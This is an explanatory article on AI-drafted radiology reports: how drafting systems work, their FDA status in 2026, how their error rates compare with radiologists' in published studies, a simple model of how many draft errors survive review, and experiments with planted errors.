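# Errors in AI-drafted radiology reports that survive radiologist review

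## From generated draft to signed report

A radiology report is the written account of what an X-ray, CT scan or other imaging study shows. It is often the only part of a radiologist's work that the doctor who ordered the study will see. Until recently, a radiologist or a supervised trainee wrote the whole report. At some hospitals, an AI model now drafts it from the images, and a radiologist checks, edits and signs the draft. The drafts contain errors, and the radiologist's review is the main step that keeps those errors out of the patient's record. Whether drafting makes reports better or worse depends on which errors the radiologist catches and how many mistakes the same radiologist would have made without a draft.

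### How radiologists write reports

Most reports follow the same structure. The header lists the examination, the reason for it and any earlier study used for comparison. The findings section describes what the images show, including normal structures. The impression, which some hospitals call the conclusion, follows in a few lines with the radiologist's interpretation and sometimes a recommendation, such as a follow-up scan. A clinician in a hurry may read only the impression, so a mistake there is more likely to affect the patient's care.

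Radiologists mostly dictate their reports into a reporting program that uses speech recognition, and they usually start from a template. A template for a normal chest X-ray already contains sentences such as "The lungs are clear" and "No pleural effusion," and the radiologist replaces any that the images contradict. Unchecked text could therefore get into reports long before AI, because a radiologist who forgot to replace a sentence would sign a report that described something abnormal as normal. But radiologists who use a normal template know that its sentences are boilerplate. An AI draft describes the particular patient, and much of it will be right, so it is harder to read with suspicion.

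By signing a report, the radiologist takes responsibility for its text, regardless of who or what drafted it. The report then enters the patient's record, and other clinicians act on it. The radiologist can change anything before signing, but later corrections go in an addendum, a note added to the report that leaves the original wording in place. From here on, "draft report" means text that AI produced before a radiologist reviewed the case, and "signed report" means the final version for which a radiologist takes responsibility. "Preliminary report" usually means a trainee's text awaiting a senior radiologist's review, though companies sometimes use the term for AI drafts too.

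### The path of a draft

*Efficiency and Quality of Generative AI–Assisted Radiograph Reporting* (Huang, Wittbrodt and colleagues, 2025) describes one drafting system. Northwestern Medicine, a 12-hospital academic health system based in Chicago, built the model itself and trained it on its own data. The model drafts reports for plain radiographs of any part of the body. When the images are complete, a server receives them from the electronic health record, along with the name of the procedure, the reason for the examination and the name of the interpreting radiologist. The model can also use one earlier study of the same patient.

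The model's input is a single square picture, 1024 pixels on a side, with the new images in the right half and the old ones in the left. A clinical radiograph commonly has 2,000 or more pixels along each edge, so the radiologist can see much finer detail than the model receives. An image encoder turns the picture into numerical features, and a language model with 125 million parameters (tiny by 2026 standards) generates the report from those features and the clinical details. The whole process takes a median of three seconds.

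The text then appears as fields in a template within PowerScribe, the reporting program that Northwestern's radiologists already used. A radiologist who wants the draft selects that template, compares the text with the images, edits it and signs. A database stores the original draft, the signed report and the time the documentation took. An auditor can compare the two versions to find which sentences of the draft survived, but can't tell from them whether an unchanged sentence is correct or contains an error that nobody noticed.

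One draft reproduced in the paper describes a right knee with a total knee replacement in the expected position, no fracture, and a large ossification at the back of the joint that "could represent an intraarticular body." It concludes that there is no sign of an acute problem with the hardware. Radiologists ordinarily write and hedge this way. A model that learns from past reports picks up their hedges along with their vocabulary, so a "could" in a draft does not necessarily indicate how reliable that sentence is.

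Huang and colleagues compare the radiologist's role to that of an attending physician who verifies and edits a trainee's report. Palmer's *FDA gives generative AI in radiology two breakthrough designation nods* (2026), an article for the health news site STAT, quotes Louis Blankemeier, chief executive of the drafting company Cognita, on the same role. Blankemeier says radiologists stop dictating whole reports and are left with "just QA-ing" (quality assurance) and correcting the text. Blankemeier also calls this a very challenging problem, given how long some reports are.

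### What counts as a drafting tool

Northwestern's model generates free text directly from the images, as do the chest X-ray tools from Cognita and from Aidoc, another radiology AI company. In other products, an image classifier gives a score or a yes-or-no answer for each abnormality on a fixed list, and reporting software then places the results in a template to make the draft. HOPPR began selling a tool of this general type, Presto, in June 2026. Presto imports findings from whichever AI models a practice has selected into each radiologist's existing templates, according to Imaging Technology News' *HOPPR Launches Presto to Help Simplify Draft Reporting in Radiology Workflows* (2026).

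These two designs should fail in different ways. If a template depends on a classifier with a fixed list of abnormalities, the draft keeps the template's normal sentence when the image shows an abnormality that is not on the list. A free-text model has no such list, so it can in principle describe anything, including findings that are not in the image.

Some tools write an impression from findings the radiologist has already dictated. Imaging Technology News (2026) describes DeepHealth's Reporting Pro as using generative AI to organize findings and draft impressions, and also as filling structured reports with the results of image-analysis tools. An impression writer can garble or drop a finding, but by then the radiologist has looked at the images and reached a view without help from the generated text. Impressions written this way therefore fall outside the definition of a draft report,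 which includes generated free text and filled templates.

### Errors in the draft and errors in the review

Suppose a chest X-ray shows two abnormalities: a small pleural effusion (fluid around the lung) on the right, and a nodule about a centimeter across in the upper left lung. An AI model produces this draft, invented here for illustration:

> FINDINGS: Small left pleural effusion. Patchy opacity in the right middle lobe, which may represent pneumonia. No pneumothorax. Heart size is normal.
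>
> IMPRESSION: Small left pleural effusion. Possible right middle lobe pneumonia.

The pneumonia is a false finding, an abnormality that the report states but the images do not show. The effusion is a misplaced finding because it is real but the draft puts it on the wrong side. The nodule is an omission, an abnormality visible on the images that the report leaves out.

A reviewer can check the pneumonia and the effusion by looking where the draft places them. The draft doesn't mention the nodule, so the reviewer can find it only by searching the images afresh. An omission can also be hard to notice because the draft explicitly denies the finding. In some of the Northwestern cases where the radiologist reported a small or uncertain pneumothorax (air that has escaped around the lung), the model's draft stated that there was no significant one.

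A grader who only matched the draft against a list of true findings would count the misplaced effusion as two errors, a false finding on the left and an omission on the right. Drafts can also misstate an abnormality's size, severity or change since an earlier study. Eun Kyoung Hong, a Stanford radiologist who has evaluated more than ten drafting models, told Palmer that they are generally weak at measuring findings and locating them precisely, and that they can still hallucinate, with large differences between models.

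A radiologist may sign a draft containing such an error because of automation bias, the tendency to rely on an automated system's suggestions, or on the lack of them, instead of checking for oneself. Psychologists who studied pilots and cockpit automation in the 1990s divided it into two forms. An error of commission means acting on a wrong suggestion, as when the radiologist leaves the pneumonia in. An error of omission means failing to act because the system gave no prompt, as when a radiologist who would otherwise have seen the nodule signs the report without it. "Omission" can therefore mean either a gap in the draft or a lapse by the reviewer, and the two often occur together.

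A wrong sentence in a signed report does not prove automation bias, because radiologists working without AI also miss nodules and sometimes see pneumonia where there is none. To show whether the draft caused the error, researchers need a comparison, such as the same cases read without a draft or with a correct one.

The companies acknowledge the problem. When Aidoc (2026) announced its own drafting tool, it listed automation bias among the "known risks of generative AI in reporting workflows." Hong worries that radiologists will dilute their expertise by "accepting some mediocre AI generated report."

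### Regulatory status in late 2026

In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates software that analyzes medical images as a medical device. The FDA's nonbinding guidance *Clinical Decision Support Software* (January 29, 2026) addresses programs that generate a proposed summary from a radiologist's own findings, for the radiologist to revise and finalize. The FDA does not intend to enforce the device requirements for such a program if it meets the agency's other criteria. If the program also analyzes the image to generate the findings, it remains a device under FDA oversight. The American College of Radiology (ACR) drew the same conclusion about image analysis from a version the FDA had issued earlier that month.

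A company needs marketing authorization to sell a device of this sort. The common route is 510(k) clearance, for which the manufacturer shows that the product is substantially equivalent to one already legally on the market. In 2026, several drafting companies have announced a Breakthrough Device Designation, which does not itself authorize sales. According to the FDA's *Breakthrough Devices Program*, the designation gives a manufacturer more contact with the agency and priority in review, but the device must still meet the usual standards for safety and effectiveness before it can be sold.

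A Breakthrough designation is very weak evidence that a tool's drafts are accurate, because it comes early, when the supporting evidence can be thin. NIH's *Breakthrough Device Designation Requests* (2023) explains that the FDA asks whether there is a "reasonable expectation" that the device will meet the program's criteria, and that applicants may support their case with published articles, preliminary studies or design documents. By June 30, 2026, the agency had granted 1,320 designations and authorized 210 of those devices, about 16%. The remaining 84% is not a failure rate, since many of those designations are recent.

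The FDA generally cannot disclose a designation before it authorizes the device, so the public record consists of what companies announce. Mosaic Clinical Technologies, a subsidiary of the large practice Radiology Partners, announced a designation for Cognita's chest X-ray model in March 2026. Aidoc announced one for First Read on June 25. Reuter (2026), in *Aidoc wins breakthrough nod for AI that reads chest X-rays*, describes a feature meant to cover more than 100 findings, but Aidoc says the designation applies to four life-threatening ones.

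Around the end of November, Harrison.ai announced an FDA Breakthrough Device Designation for software that drafts reports from the current image, relevant earlier images, the clinical history and previous reports. The company's press release, *Harrison.ai Receives FDA Breakthrough Device Designation for Foundation Model Based Draft Radiology Reporting* (2026), describes the device as investigational and not cleared or approved. Aidoc includes the same notice for First Read, and ReachMD found equivalent language in the announcement for Cognita's model.

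In June, Palmer reported that the FDA had authorized none of the generative tools then competing to turn images into draft reports. Healthcare Dive reported a narrow exception, a DeepHealth breast ultrasound product that received 510(k) clearance that summer. It analyzes the images, characterizes the shape, orientation and margin of suspicious lesions, and generates a report with key findings and impressions. That is a much smaller task than drafting a chest X-ray report, which has to account for everything in the image.

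In September, the FDA also cleared a DeepHealth chest X-ray product that runs on a foundation model, a large model adaptable to many tasks. Imaging Technology News' *FDA Clears Chest X-ray Solution from DeepHealth* (2026) describes it as computer-aided detection, which marks suspected abnormalities and leaves the report to the radiologist. As of early December 2026, no tool that drafts a full chest X-ray report appears to have FDA clearance.

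Hospitals use such tools anyway, as research. Palmer found them in use at Radiology Partners practices and among Aidoc's customers, in studies that institutional review boards (ethics committees for research on people) had approved. Hartford HealthCare in Connecticut was about to try First Read in its emergency departments and intensive care units. Northwestern's study also had such approval, and its radiologists used the drafts for reports they signed in live patient care.

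The law is less clear about what is required of a practice that adapts a general image-and-language model for its own use. Mosaic has petitioned the FDA to settle part of this question. According to AuntMinnie's *Radiology Partners unit Mosaic petitions FDA on imaging AI regulation*, Mosaic argues that models designed and marketed for diagnostic imaging are devices even if the buyer fine-tunes them, and that the legal exemption for the practice of medicine does not change this. Mosaic has a commercial stake in the answer because it is seeking clearance for Cognita's model, and competitors that could skip clearance would reach hospitals sooner.

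## How many errors drafts contain, and how to calculate what reaches the signed report

In a large blinded comparison of reports on the same chest X-rays, radiologists found a critical error in 4.6% of unedited AI drafts and 3.0% of radiologist-written reports. In other results, AI drafts had anywhere from less than half to three times as many serious errors as radiologists' reports, depending on the model. The number of errors that reach the signed report also depends on what reviewers catch.

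### Drafts and radiologists' reports under the same graders

The 4.6% comes from *A Multimodal AI Assistant for Longitudinal Chest X-Ray Reporting* (Sharma, Reynolds and colleagues, 2025), a test of MAIRA-X, which Microsoft and the Mayo Clinic developed from 2.4 million Mayo chest X-ray studies. Nine Mayo radiologists graded the reports for 561 studies. Three of them graded each report, without knowing whether AI or a colleague had written it. They found no critical error in 95.4% of gradings of the AI drafts and 97.0% of gradings of the radiologists' originals. The difference is small but unlikely to be due to chance.

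Most of the difference between drafts and originals in errors of all kinds came from omissions. Graders added a missing finding to 12.7% of the drafts and 8.0% of the originals. Errors they could fix by changing or deleting a sentence were almost as common in the originals (11.0%) as in the drafts (12.3%). These errors include invented findings, wrong locations, and sentences that deny an abnormality the images show. A draft that denies a visible nodule also omits it, so 12.7% probably understates the omissions. MAIRA-X was also weak at recognizing misplaced catheters and tubes, which are rare but often need immediate action.

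Eui Jin Hwang of Seoul National University Hospital and colleagues found a different pattern with KARA-CXR, a model from the Korean company Soombit.ai, in a study published in *Radiology* in September 2025. According to AuntMinnie's *Radiologists deem AI x-ray reports clinically acceptable*, seven thoracic radiologists judged 88.4% of the drafts and 89.2% of the radiologists' reports acceptable with at most minor revision, and there was no detectable difference between the two. ReachMD's *Clinical Validation Of Generative AI For Chest Radiograph Reporting* (2026) reports that the X-rays came from 1,539 people in intensive care, an emergency department, health checkups and a public outpatient dataset. The comparison with radiologists excluded intensive care.

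Although those rates are nearly equal, the drafts missed fewer than half as many abnormal X-rays as the radiologists' reports did and raised about three times as many false alarms. The drafts identified 81.2% of the X-rays with a "referable" abnormality, roughly one that needs further attention, and the radiologists' reports identified 59.4%. Among X-rays without a referable abnormality, the drafts were correct on 81.0% and the radiologists' reports on 93.6%.

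Whether the drafts or the radiologists make fewer errors in total depends on the share of X-rays that are abnormal. At Hwang's rates, if 200 of 1,000 X-rays were abnormal (an invented share), the drafts would miss 38 of them and raise 152 false alarms, for 190 errors in total. The radiologists would miss 81 and raise 51 false alarms, for 132 errors. The drafts would make fewer errors only if more than about 37% of the X-rays were abnormal, and this comparison weights a missed cancer and an unnecessary follow-up scan equally.

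Hong, Ham and colleagues (2025) used a stricter test in *Diagnostic Accuracy and Clinical Value of a Domain-specific Multimodal Generative AI Model*. Four radiologists graded reports on 2,145 chest X-rays, giving 8,580 ratings for each source of reports, and accepted a report only if they would endorse it as their own without changes. They accepted 70.5% of the domain-specific model's drafts, 73.3% of the radiologists' reports and 29.6% of the reports from GPT-4Vision, an older general-purpose OpenAI model.

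One of the drafts, reproduced in AuntMinnie's *Generative AI model shows promise in chest x-ray study*, correctly reported a broken left collarbone that the radiologist's report had left out. It also reported a left pneumothorax that none of the three reference radiologists saw, and referred to a CT scan that the model had never received. If a reviewer had accepted the draft unchanged, the signed report would have included the missed fracture but also a false pneumothorax. Deleting the pneumothorax and the reference to the CT scan would have made it better than the radiologist's original report.

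Huang, Zhu and Ni (2026), in *Effectiveness, Safety, and Workflow Burden of Large Language Model–Based Medical Report Generation*, break Hong's ratings down by type of error. False-positive findings turned up in 11.3% of the ratings of drafts and 9.7% of the ratings of radiologists' reports, and false negatives in 18.5% and 17.8%. Anyone who checks these figures should know that the running text of the review prints 1,527 as the count behind the 11.3%. The correct count is 971, as in the review's own table. (The abstract of Hong's paper has a slip too, a denominator of 8,680 where only 8,580 gives 70.5%.)

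Huang, Zhu and Ni found 101 studies of AI-generated medical reports, rated none of them at low risk of bias, and could not combine results for any outcome across studies. Only five were prospective or set in real clinical work. They had high or serious concerns about how researchers handled failed or unusable reports in all 68 technical validation studies. If researchers leave out such reports without saying so, the published error rates will be too low.

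Error rates vary widely between models. Lim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Comparative evaluation of generative AI models for chest radiograph report generation*, ran five models on the same 478 emergency patients. Three thoracic radiologists graded the reports with RADPEER, the American College of Radiology's scale for disagreement with a colleague's report. Its worst grade, 3b, marks an unacceptable and clinically significant miss. AIRead's reports received a 3b in 5.3% of ratings, radiologists' reports in 13.9%, and the other four models' reports in 16.8% to 43.0%.

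AIRead's result is striking, but the radiologists' reports were easy to beat. Half were five words or fewer. Residents wrote most of the earlier ones, and board-certified radiologists wrote the later ones while also covering for doctors on strike. AIRead comes from Soombit.ai, which employs at least one of the paper's authors. AIRead, KARA-CXR and Hong's model also appear to be related. KARA-CXR and Hong's model are both described as trained on about 8.8 million reports from 42 institutions, and Lim and colleagues cite Hong's paper for AIRead. These three encouraging results should therefore count for less than three independent ones.

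### "Acceptable," "critical error" and "needs editing"

Sharma's graders called an error critical if it might affect the patient's care or required a call to the clinician. They called it insignificant if it needed correcting but would not change management, such as a missed hiatal hernia after surgery. In Sharma's set of drafts, 4.6% of reports had a critical error, 20.7% needed some correction, and 2.6% of sentences were wrong. Rates per report run much higher than rates per sentence because a report has several sentences and one wrong sentence is enough to require an edit.

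Hong defined "acceptable" as acceptable without changes, while Hwang's main criterion allowed minor revision. *CXR-LLaVA* (Lee, Youn and colleagues, 2025) reported results at both thresholds for an older model. The table gives all of these results as failure rates.

| Model | Source | A report fails if it | AI drafts | Radiologists' reports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MAIRA-X | Sharma and colleagues | has a critical error | 4.6% | 3.0% |
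| MAIRA-X | Sharma and colleagues | needs any correction | 20.7% | 15.4% |
| KARA-CXR | AuntMinnie | needs more than minor revision | 11.6% | 10.8% |
| KARA-CXR | AuntMinnie | needs any revision | 33.2% | 24.3% |
| Hong's model | Hong and colleagues | needs any change | 29.5% | 26.7% |
| CXR-LLaVA | Lee and colleagues | needs more than minor revision | 27.3% | 16.0% |
| CXR-LLaVA | Lee and colleagues | needs any revision | 48.7% | 46.0% |
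| AIRead | Lim and colleagues | has an unacceptable, clinically significant miss | 5.3% | 13.9% |
| AIRead | Lim and colleagues | needs any revision | 41.8% | 56.5% |

KARA-CXR matched the radiologists on the lenient threshold but fell behind on the strict one, which suggests that its extra faults were mostly small. CXR-LLaVA came close to the radiologists on the strict threshold, with nearly as many reports needing no revision, but graders rejected 22% of its drafts outright, against 12% of the radiologists' reports. A company could make either model look equal to a radiologist by publishing results for only one threshold.

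The hallucination rate also needs careful reading, because Lim's graders counted only content that could not have come from a single frontal X-ray, such as a comparison with an earlier study. They would not have counted an invented pneumothorax. AIRead could therefore have a hallucination rate of 0.3% and still report a nodule or mass in 12.6% of the patients whose CT showed none, compared with 3.0% for the radiologists' reports.

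Graders also disagree with one another. In the MAIRA-X study, more than 80% of the errors were flagged by only one of the three graders. The three most senior radiologists then reviewed every case in which anyone had flagged a critical error, and decided by majority. The critical error rates fell to 3.1% for drafts and 1.2% for the radiologists' original reports, but the ratio between them rose from about 1.5 to about 2.5.

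Nobody re-examined the reports that no grader had flagged. A grader who compares a finished report with the images does much the same job as a radiologist who reviews a draft, and can overlook the same errors, such as a nodule the report omits. Studies of this design may therefore undercount the errors most likely to survive review.

### From draft errors to signed errors

Four quantities connect the draft to the signed report. All four refer to a single point the report has to get right, such as whether there is fluid around the left lung.

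- *q* is the chance that the draft is wrong on the point.
- *s* is the survival rate, the chance that the signed report is still wrong after the draft was wrong.
- *e* is the chance that the radiologist gets the point wrong although the draft had it right, for example by deleting a true finding.
- *u* is the chance that the radiologist would get it wrong with no draft.

The draft is wrong with probability *q*, and a share *s* of those errors survives. It is right with probability 1 − *q*, and the radiologist spoils a share *e* of those. Adding the two gives:

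> signed error rate = *q*·*s* + (1 − *q*)·*e*

Drafting improves accuracy when the signed error rate is below *u*. Suppose, with invented numbers, that *q* is 8%, *s* is 40%, *e* is 1% and *u* is 5%. The signed error rate is then 0.08 × 0.40 + 0.92 × 0.01 = 0.0412, or 4.1%. Drafting would cut errors by nearly a fifth, even though the drafts are wrong more often than the unaided radiologist and two in five of their errors survive review.

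Setting the total equal to *u* and solving for *s* gives the break-even survival rate:

> break-even *s* = (*u* − (1 − *q*)·*e*) / *q*

The break-even survival rate in this example is (0.05 − 0.0092) / 0.08 = 0.51. If more than 51% of the draft errors survived, the radiologist would do better without drafts. The result is also sensitive to *e*, which applies to the 92% of points where the draft is right. Raising *e* from 1% to 2% lowers the break-even rate to about 40%, which eliminates the benefit in the example.

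The gain is very uneven. The next table shows what happens to 10,000 points in the example, assuming the unaided radiologist errs equally often whether or not the draft would have been wrong.

| | Points | Errors without drafts | Errors with drafts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Draft wrong | 800 | 40 | 320 |
| Draft right | 9,200 | 460 | 92 |
| All | 10,000 | 500 | 412 |

When the draft is wrong, the radiologist now makes eight times as many errors as before. An experiment that used only wrong drafts would measure that increase accurately and make drafting look very harmful, even though a hospital would accurately measure a fall in its total error rate. Experiments that plant errors in drafts estimate *s*, but they can't show whether drafting helps without the other three quantities.

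The eightfold figure is probably too harsh, because an X-ray that misleads the model is often hard for people too. Tanno, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *Collaboration between clinicians and vision–language models in radiology report generation*, give figures that show the overlap. They tested Flamingo-CXR, a Google model, on X-rays of inpatients and outpatients in India. Both the draft and the human report contained a clinically significant error in 24.8% of cases, only the draft in 22.8%, and only the human report in 14.0%. The human report was therefore faulty in 52% of the cases where the draft was faulty, and in 27% of the others. (These rates are far above Mayo's, partly because of the sample. In an earlier version of the study, Tanno, Barrett and colleagues (2023), in *Consensus, dissensus and synergy between clinicians and specialist foundation models*, chose 200 abnormal cases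 out of 250 from India.)

If the same two-to-one ratio held in the invented example, the unaided radiologist would make about 74 errors on the 800 points where the draft is wrong. Drafting would multiply errors on those points by a little over four, though total errors would still fall from 500 to 412. Comparing *s* with the average rate *u* overstates the harm wrong drafts do, so researchers must compare *s* with the unaided error rate on the same cases.

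Published rates can give a rough ceiling for *s*. If reviewers never spoiled a correct draft (*e* = 0), the break-even value of *s* would be *u* / *q*. This is 3.0 / 4.6, or 65%, with the original gradings of MAIRA-X, and 1.2 / 3.1, or 39%, with the senior radiologists' consensus. Both calculations use the same model and reports, so the tolerable survival rate depends heavily on who decides what counts as critical. Any value of *e* above zero lowers both ceilings.

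### Why each type of error needs its own survival rate

A single value of *s* could be misleading. In Hwang's figures, the false-alarm rate was 19.0% for the drafts and 6.4% for the radiologists, so reviewers would have to remove about two-thirds of the drafts' false alarms to match radiologists working alone. The miss rate was 18.8% for the drafts and 40.6% for the radiologists. Even if reviewers added none of the missing abnormalities, the signed reports would miss fewer than radiologists working alone, provided the reviewers did not delete too many correct findings. An overall survival rate of 40%, for example, could therefore hide a fall in misses and a rise in false alarms.

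The share of errors that survive review probably also differs by type, because a reviewer can check a false finding where the draft places it but has to search the whole image for an omission. A misplaced finding is partly correct, so a reviewer who sees the effusion described in a draft may not notice that the draft puts it on the wrong side.

Models differ in the mix of errors they make. Suppose that 10% of false findings, 40% of misplaced findings and 70% of omissions survive review, again with invented numbers. Two models are each wrong on 8% of points:

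| | False findings | Misplaced findings | Omissions | Draft errors that reach the signed report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 3% | 1% | 4% | 3.5% |
| Model B | 6% | 1% | 1% | 1.7% |

About twice as many errors reach signed reports from Model A's drafts as from Model B's, although the drafts are equally accurate. The average survival rate, *s*, is 44% for A and 21% for B, so a hospital that measured *s* with one model could not use that value for the other.

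Real models vary in this way. In Tanno and colleagues' 2023 version, graders most often attributed errors in Flamingo-CXR's drafts to the finding itself or its location, and errors in human reports to the finding or its severity. Omissions can dominate outside chest X-rays as well. In *A multiview video–text model detects obstructive coronary stenosis*, two readers rated 76% of AI-written reports on angiograms (X-ray films of the heart's arteries) usable, compared with 88% of reports by the doctors who had performed the procedure. The readers flagged invented findings about equally often in the two groups. When they rejected an AI report, it was nearly always because it had missed a serious narrowing.

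For a single finding, the signed miss rate can depend almost entirely on how many omissions survive review. One of Lim's five models, Lingshu, missed all nine pneumothoraces, while the radiologists' reports missed two. For patients with a pneumothorax, *q* would then be 100% and the signed miss rate would equal *s*. A reviewer working from Lingshu's drafts would have to add at least seven of the nine to match those radiologists, who worked without a draft.

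## Experiments with errors planted in reports

To measure what share of errors survive review, researchers have to know which sentences of a draft are wrong before a radiologist reviews it. Hospital databases don't contain this information, so some researchers plant errors themselves. They take reports they believe to be correct, move a finding to the other side of the body, delete one or invent one, and keep a list of the changes. Radiologists who haven't seen the list then review the reports, and the researchers count how many of the planted errors remain.

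Experiments with planted errors come in two versions. In a proofreading study, readers receive only the report text and mark whatever looks wrong. In a draft-editing study, they receive the text as a draft alongside the images, correct it and sign it. The larger experiments described here are all proofreading studies, which are far cheaper to run, but draft editing is much closer to what a radiologist does with an AI draft.

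### What a reader can find without the images

A proofreader can catch an error if it conflicts with something else in the text or makes no sense on its own. If the findings describe a fracture of the left fifth finger and the impression puts it on the right, one of them must be wrong. The same goes for a liver lesion that measures 1.2 cm in one section and 1.2 mm in the next.

The invented chest X-ray draft from the first section contains no such conflict, because its impression repeats all three errors in its findings. A perfect proofreader would catch none of them. A drafting model that writes its impression to match its findings will often produce consistent errors like these, and proofreading studies provide little evidence about them.

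Zhou, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Error Detection and Correction in Chinese Radiology Reports Using Large Language Models*, show how much a text-only design leaves out. To study real errors rather than planted ones, they collected 4,480 reports that radiologists at a hospital in Wenzhou had modified. They then discarded misdiagnoses, disputed cases, and reports whose errors they could verify only by looking at the images again, which left fewer than a third of the reports. These exclusions would have removed a report with a missed nodule or an invented pneumothorax before any reader saw it.

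Readers who can see the images can in principle find every type of error. This makes the researchers' job harder, because they must establish what the images show and decide whether each edit fixed the planted error.

### How many errors proofreaders catch

Gertz, Dratsch and colleagues (2024), in *Potential of GPT-4 for Detecting Errors in Radiology Reports*, ran the proofreading experiment that later studies have built on. They mainly wanted to know whether GPT-4 could proofread, and included six radiologists for comparison. They collected 200 reports on X-rays, CT and MRI from one institution and planted 150 errors in 100 of them. No report had more than three errors, according to *GPT-4 Matches Radiologists in Detecting Errors in Radiology Reports* (2024), an announcement from the Radiological Society of North America, which published the paper.

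The two senior radiologists caught 89.3% of the errors on average. The two attendings averaged 80.0%, as did the two residents. The best reader, one of the seniors, missed eight of the 150 errors.

The errors fell into five categories: omission, insertion, spelling, side confusion and "other." *Can GPT-4 Improve Accuracy in Radiology Reports?* (Hall, 2024) reported that senior radiologists caught 91% of the side confusions and residents caught 89%. The less experienced readers had more trouble with omissions, and GPT-4 caught more of these than the attendings or the residents did.

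*Error Detection in Emergency Radiology Reports Using a Large Language Model* (Shen, Wu and colleagues, 2026) used the same five categories and published counts for every reader. Twelve radiologists proofread 100 Chinese emergency reports, with 64 errors planted across half of them. The table pools the four readers in each grade.

| Type of error | Number planted | Seniors caught | Attendings caught | Residents caught |
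|---|---|---|---|---|
| Side confusion | 18 | 88% | 75% | 57% |
| Insertion | 8 | 88% | 59% | 41% |
| Omission | 12 | 75% | 67% | 44% |
| Spelling | 14 | 77% | 64% | 54% |
| Other | 12 | 77% | 65% | 23% |

(One attending's counts by category add up to 41, but the paper gives that reader a total of 44, so the attendings' column may be slightly low.)

Side confusion was again among the easier errors to catch, at least for seniors and attendings. But individual results varied widely. One attending caught all 18 side confusions, while the four residents caught 5, 7, 14 and 15. With that much variation within a grade, Gertz's averages for two readers per grade could easily have been different with other radiologists.

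The category names are also misleading when applied to AI drafts. Shen's team used "omission" for missing text, as in a report whose findings describe fluid in the sinuses but whose impression reads "Normal study." Their example of an insertion is an impression that calls a fracture nondisplaced after the findings describe a displaced fragment. A careful reader can find both errors by comparing the findings with the impression. The seniors' score of 75% on omissions therefore doesn't measure how likely a reviewer is to notice a nodule missing from a draft.

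Results were similar in Zhou's study, which used real errors. In a set of 200 reports, half with errors, junior radiologists caught 80% of the errors and seniors 78%. Both groups did best on location discrepancies, where juniors caught 88% and seniors 93%. One of the two non-physician readers caught 72% of the location discrepancies, so a large part of that task requires attention and very little knowledge of radiology.

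Radiologists did much worse on head CT reports. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Large-Scale Validation of the Feasibility of GPT-4 as a Proofreading Tool*, planted errors in 300 reports from a public database of intensive care patients. Individual human readers missed between 31% and 67% of the factual errors, despite taking 82 to 121 seconds per report, compared with averages of 43 to 67 seconds for the three grades in Gertz's study.

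A study of GPT-4 as a proofreader of head CT reports compared it with eight human readers, according to AuntMinnie's *GPT-4 could prove useful proofreading CT reports*. The study divided errors into factual ones, such as wrong measurements, and interpretive ones, such as omitted findings. *GPT-4 as a Proofreading Tool for Head CT Reports*, an article on HealthManagement.org, adds that the readers were radiologists and neurologists and that factual errors also included wrong lesion locations. GPT-4 caught 84% of the interpretive errors, and the readers did about as well.

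Perhaps the readers followed the report's overall meaning and noticed when the impression did not fit, but did not check each number. That would be a problem for AI drafts, because measurement and precise location are the weaknesses Hong identified in drafting models. It would also explain why Gertz's rates are so much higher, since a reader can spot a misspelling or a switched side without looking up a figure. The detection rate in these experiments depends heavily on which errors the researchers plant.

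None of these percentages is an estimate of *s*, the survival rate of errors in AI drafts. The readers knew they were looking for errors, and about half the reports had one. According to Hall, Gertz and colleagues concede that their readers may have been more careful because they knew they were being observed. A radiologist working through a long list of mostly correct drafts has less reason to be suspicious. But that radiologist also has the images, which could reveal a wrong side that can't be detected from the text alone. Errors could therefore survive more or less often in practice than in proofreading.

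### Editing a draft with the images open

Acosta, Dogra and colleagues (2024), in *The Impact of AI Assistance on Radiology Reporting*, planted errors in drafts and let readers see the images. They divided 20 chest CT scans from a public dataset into two sets of ten, matched for patient age, sex and case complexity. One board-certified radiologist and two residents read all 20, each working from a draft for one set and from a normal template for the other. The team lost one report to a recording error, leaving 30 written from drafts and 29 from templates.

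GPT-4 drafted each report by inserting the findings from the patient's original report into a normal chest CT template, so no model analyzed the scans. In half the cases, GPT-4 then added one to three errors, such as a false positive or a false negative. The reporting screen highlighted every abnormal finding in the draft, whether or not it was true. Readers checked the scan, edited the text and signed the report. An experienced radiologist outside the reader group then checked all the signed reports for clinically significant errors.

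The reports that began as drafts had an average of 0.27 clinically significant errors, and those that began as templates had 0.38, a difference that was not statistically significant. The median time per report fell from 573 to 435 seconds, a statistically significant drop of 24%. For one of the three readers, the median fell only from 904 to 879 seconds, and the mean rose.

Acosta and colleagues describe the stable accuracy despite planted errors as "promising" and ask for larger trials. The result does not show that the readers caught the planted errors. The averages correspond to about eight errors in 30 reports with drafts and eleven in 29 without. In a simple calculation that treats errors as independent, these counts are compatible with anything from roughly 70% fewer errors with drafts to 75% more.

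The paper also does not give the number of planted errors that survived. About 15 of the 30 assisted reports started from a draft with errors, so there were somewhere between 15 and 45 planted errors. The survival rate could have been anywhere from zero, if the readers introduced all eight errors in the signed reports, to 53%, if all eight were planted and there were only 15 planted errors.

Some planted errors may have survived without being counted, because the grader recorded only clinically significant ones. *RadMatch* (2026), a project on automatic scoring of radiology reports, suggests that this happens often. All the errors it injected were meant to be clinically significant, but four radiologists who did not know this judged 71% of the invented findings they logged to be insignificant, since an extra finding is often benign.

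Acosta's drafts were also unusually good. Half reworked the original radiologist's findings, so the reader began with another radiologist's answer. The other half did the same but contained one to three planted errors. Apart from those errors, *q* (in the previous section's notation) was close to zero. A real model would add its own mistakes, which tend to occur where the image is confusing. GPT-4 made up the planted errors without seeing the scan, so it might place a false nodule in clear lung, where a reader could dismiss it at a glance.

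Highlighting probably affected the types of error differently. It marked every false finding, but an omission appeared as an unhighlighted sentence reporting normal findings. A reader short of time could check only the highlighted phrases, though the study is too small to show whether anyone did.

Two of the three readers were residents, who may edit drafts differently from experienced radiologists. Four of the seven authors worked part-time for a2z Radiology AI, including one of its co-founders. Those ties don't invalidate the measurements, but they are a reason to have researchers with no commercial interest repeat the experiment.

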